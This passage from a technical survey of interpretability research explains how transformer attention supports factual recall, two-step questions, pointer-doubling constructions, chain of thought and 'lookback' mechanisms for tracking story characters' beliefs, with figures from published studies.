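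This decomposition needs a set of features in advance. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few directions in the space that queries and keys share. A head gives a high score when the query and the key have matching features along these directions. They analyzed the method mathematically and tested it in a simplified setting, then used it to find interpretable directions in large language models.

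An earlier study, *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), retraced parts of the 26-head name circuit at this finer level. It identified features that the heads use to communicate and showed redundant paths in more detail than head-level tracing had.

### The circuit as a test case in 2026

The name circuit has become a standard example in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the work on it among the studies that brought circuit analysis from image models to language models. They also argue that research on such mechanisms needs a common evaluation standard. *CircuitKIT* (2026) provides some of the tools for such a standard. It combines thirteen discovery algorithms and six diagnostic tests in one library, so researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

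The circuit is a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research because it is well known, and they may have learned the answer from their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads and lists specific ones. The response credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also lists head 5.8 as a standard induction head, whereas Wang and colleagues named 5.5 and described 5.8 as a weaker, less clear case.

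GPT-5 made a more basic mistake when it said the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that these heads work mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend.

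## Recalling facts and answering two-step questions

Unlike the names sentence, "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to get "Apple" from its weights. Attention still has to bring the subject, "Beats Music", and the relation, "is owned by", to the last position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces when each of these arrives.

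### Blocking attention in a window of layers

Their method, *attention knockout*, stops the last position $t$ from reading a chosen set of positions $S$. In every head, it sets

$$\text{score}_{tj} = -\infty \quad \text{for every } j \text{ in } S,$$

as the causal mask does for later positions. Geva and colleagues did this in a window of neighboring layers and moved the window up through the model. They used nine layers at a time in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and five in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. A window is more informative than a single layer because the same information can often cross in the layer above or below. When they blocked the relation words in GPT-2 one layer at a time, the prediction hardly changed.

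Geva and colleagues tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. Blocking the relation words, meaning everything outside the subject, lowered the probability of the answer by at most 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the drop was largest in later layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation before the subject, and this order also held when the relation came first in the text.

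These figures are relative drops in probability, not in accuracy. An answer whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 has had a 60% drop but may still be the model's top choice.

Part of the drop is unrelated to facts. Blocking the first position hurt the prediction whatever token was there, probably because that position serves as the attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left that position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, in the same order.

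Knocking out attention in only a window of layers still lets information travel by other routes, such as through earlier layers or the position of "owned", so the model may still use the blocked words even if the drop is small.

### Building the subject's vector and reading the answer

Most of the information about the subject comes from its last token, here "Music", the only token in the name that can attend to all the others. Geva and colleagues examined the vector at this position by converting it into a ranking of tokens, as the model does with its final vector. In GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

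The early MLPs do most of this enrichment. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last position cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing attention outputs there cut it by less than 30%.

The enriched vector contains many facts, and attention layers often extract the one that answers the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The attention layers weren't simply copying the top token from the subject's own vector, where the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. In 30% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV circuit links the subject directly to the answer, such as one that maps "iPod" to "Apple". Such a head supplies part of the fact as well as moving information between positions.

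Geva and colleagues describe the last position as using the relation to query the subject. Within any single head, though, the OV circuit converts a given subject vector into the same output whatever the relation is, so the relation can change only how strongly each head reads the subject or what the MLPs do with the result. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a finer method than knockout, such as path patching.

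### How general the sequence is

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined the enrichment stage in 17 models. They added noise to the subject's embedding and then restored the output of one component at a time. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs at the subject's last token helped most, consistent with the earlier work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers helped more.

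The Qwen result is less certain. In a second test, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector and found that keeping the attention outputs corrupted made little difference. They then removed the outputs of five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top predictions were related to the subject, and the results again pointed to attention. They think the second test conflicts with the others because it fails to suppress attention properly.

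None of these tests measures whether the relation reaches the last position earlier than the subject does, so the evidence for that order is much narrower than the evidence that a fact-rich vector forms at the subject.

### Two facts in one question

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model needs two facts. It has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, and from him to Yoko Ono. Researchers usually call this a two-hop question, where each hop is a fact, not a move between token positions.

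In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed those that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may have linked the song to her without using Lennon. They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

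The researchers used *Patchscopes* to find where each entity first appears. This method inserts a vector from the question into a different prompt that asks the model to describe what the vector represents. If the model writes about John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered questions. The last two columns concern a repair experiment on the wrong answers.

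| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at last position | Answer at last position | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
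| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the last position. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model completes the first step at "Imagine", passes the result to the last position through the middle layers, and completes the second step there. They could read the bridge at "Imagine" in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, so the model may answer some of the others in another way.

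### Feeding a late vector back

This sequence may explain why a model can store both facts and still answer the two-step question incorrectly. The early layers map "Imagine" to "John Lennon". By the time the second step can use this result, the computation has moved past those layers, and the later ones may not contain the fact about Lennon's spouse.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues used *back-patching*. They saved the vector at one position after a late layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the vector at that position in an earlier layer, so the model processed it through the layers in between a second time. This corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. At the last position, back-patching worked best when the vector came from an upper layer and went into a low one, as expected if the second step needed the early layers.

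The repair rates are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. Inserting unrelated vectors equally often would show how many are. Biran and colleagues point out that back-patching is also not a practical way to answer questions, because one would have to know which pair to use.

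The timing evidence for "hopping too late" is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in wrongly answered questions than in correctly answered ones, by at most three layers on average. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. A late first step may explain some failures, but the repairs suggest that the later layers' capabilities matter at least as much.

### Whether the steps happen in order

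Two studies from 2026 describe the sequence of steps differently. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a clear transition from the first step to the second in a trained model. After layer 5, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation. The study suggests that the bridge entity is available at the first relation's position by then.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 on questions with two to four steps and found that, at the last position, entities from later steps were often readable before entities from earlier ones. The paper proposes a "recall-and-extract" account in place of a strict order of steps. In three of the six models in the 2024 study, the answer also appears before the bridge at the last position on average, although each average covers only the questions in which that entity was readable.

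This reversal could occur even if the model completes the first step at "Imagine". A head at the last position could read "John Lennon" there and convert it directly into "Yoko Ono", as the earlier head converts "iPod" into "Apple". The last position would then never need to represent Lennon. Evidence that the two steps don't happen in strict order at one position is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the first step.

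### How many layers k steps need

All the heads in a layer read the vectors that the previous layer produced, so a read that depends on the result of another read has to happen in a later layer. Following a chain of $k$ lookups one step at a time therefore takes at least $k$ layers, but a model can sometimes use fewer by working on all parts of the chain at once.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this with an extended version of the induction task. From the last token, find its most recent earlier occurrence and move to the token after it. Repeat this $k$ times. For the text

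b a e b c a b e b d e a,

the last "a" leads to the "b" in position 7. The previous "b" is in position 4, so the next move leads to the "c" in position 5. The answer is "b" for one step and "c" for two.

Their construction uses one head per layer. The first two layers form an induction circuit, with which each position finds its own next position in the chain. The model stores that location as a *pointer*. In layer 3, each position reads the position that its pointer indicates and copies the pointer stored there, which leads one step further. Every later layer does the same, so the distance doubles each time. For $k = 8$, the work takes five layers:

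| After layer | What each position has found |
|---|---|
| 1 | The token before it |
| 2 | The position 1 step along its chain |
| 3 | The position 2 steps along |
| 4 | The position 4 steps along |
| 5 | The position 8 steps along, and the token there |

Sanford and colleagues give the number of layers as $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For six steps, this formula gives four layers, but the doubling has covered only four steps after four layers, so the logarithm should apparently be rounded up. For $k = 8$, rounding up or down gives five layers.

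Their experimental results are also consistent with rounding up. They trained small transformers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on 100-token texts with chains of up to 16 steps. Models with four layers learned chains of up to four steps, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16. The attention patterns in the trained models closely resembled the construction.

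They also proved that the number of layers must grow with $\log k$ for transformers of limited width, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing. Recurrent models and transformers that use sparse attention with windows and global tokens need at least $k$ layers unless they are much larger.

Doubling is unlikely to help as much with facts stored in the weights. It works in the artificial task because every link is in the text, so all the positions can find their next step at the same time. In the question about "Imagine", no position represents John Lennon until the first step is complete, so the model has to do the two steps in order unless it has stored a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono.

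Ordinary training doesn't necessarily find a short construction, even when one exists. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, using two-step questions whose facts were all in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each, named another person born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model reliably did better.

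With no other text in the prompt, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than 5 points away from guessing. Changing the wording or mixing attention with recurrent layers didn't make the models reliable. Missing knowledge in the later layers can't explain this, because the prompt contained every fact. A shortage of layers is also unlikely to explain it, since the construction by Sanford and colleagues needs only three layers for two steps. General pretraining apparently gave these models little ability to chain the two lookups.

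### Extra passes through the layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so a later step can use the same stored facts as an earlier one. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested this kind of model on chains of 2 to 25 relations, with one to six loops. At each step, the model combines the entity it has just retrieved with the next relation to select the following fact. Information about the next entity developed in the vector while information about the current one was still there.

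Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, has a similar effect in an ordinary transformer. If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input. The early layers can then enrich "John Lennon" like any other subject, and the second step becomes a question about a single fact. Back-patching sends one vector through some of the layers again, whereas each written token starts a new pass through all of them. In a 32-layer model, ten written tokens allow up to 320 layers of sequential computation before the pass that produces the answer.

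The new pass starts with the embedding of the written token, so it doesn't receive the whole vector that produced the token. It can still read the keys and values that earlier positions stored at each layer. Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought to work far better than back-patching when the only aim is to answer correctly.

Writing out intermediate steps can replace layers, but it loses some of the advantage of working in parallel. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least $k$ written tokens for their $k$-step task, unless it is very wide, and that about $k$ are enough. For eight steps, about eight written tokens replace the four extra layers in the construction.

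### Lookbacks

Large models can also use pointers when processing ordinary language. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested models on short stories about two people. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains, so it has to find the drink that goes with both Carla and the cup.

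Researchers found a mechanism they call a *lookback*, which retrieves information, the *payload*, from an earlier position. Early layers copy a reference to two positions. The copy at the position that holds the payload is the *address*, and the copy at the position where the model will need it is the *pointer*. A later head uses the pointer in its query and the address in its key. Because the two match, the head attends to the address's position and copies the payload to the pointer's position.

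The references here are *ordering IDs*, which record whether a person, object or drink came first or second in the story. The model answers the question with two lookbacks:

1. The position of "coffee" receives the IDs for Carla and the cup as its address. The final position receives the same IDs from the question as its pointer. The match retrieves the ID of the drink, "second".
2. The final position uses "second" as a new pointer, finds the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

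An induction head also finds its target by matching a query with a key, but the repeated word is already at the query position. In a lookback, attention has to copy the reference to both the query and key positions before the two can match.

Prakash and colleagues tested the second lookback with a different story, in which the people and objects appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were new. Its right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the vector at the final position from this story into the original one, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the vector already contained the drink. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. At those layers, the vector evidently contained "first",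 and the model used it to find the drink.

The word "coffee" thus moves directly to the final position, between layers 52 and 56. The references that direct this read move much earlier, and the position of "coffee" already has its address by layers 33–38. The late head can therefore read what is already there, which fits the earlier finding that the second half of a similar Llama model adds little at earlier positions that later positions use.

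Another version of the stories shows how patching one place at a time can miss a lookback. When the text said that one character could observe the other, the model used a third lookback to include what that character saw. Prakash and colleagues replaced vectors with those from a story in which the character could see the other's actions. Replacing only the vectors at the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23, and replacing only those at the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone because the pointer and address no longer matched. Replacing both sets together worked throughout this range.

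They found evidence of the same mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and tested them on stories from another dataset. The main stories had only two characters and two objects, so the experiments don't show how well ordering IDs work in a long text with many people. Each main experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly, which leaves open whether failures come from a bad pointer, a bad address or a missing payload.
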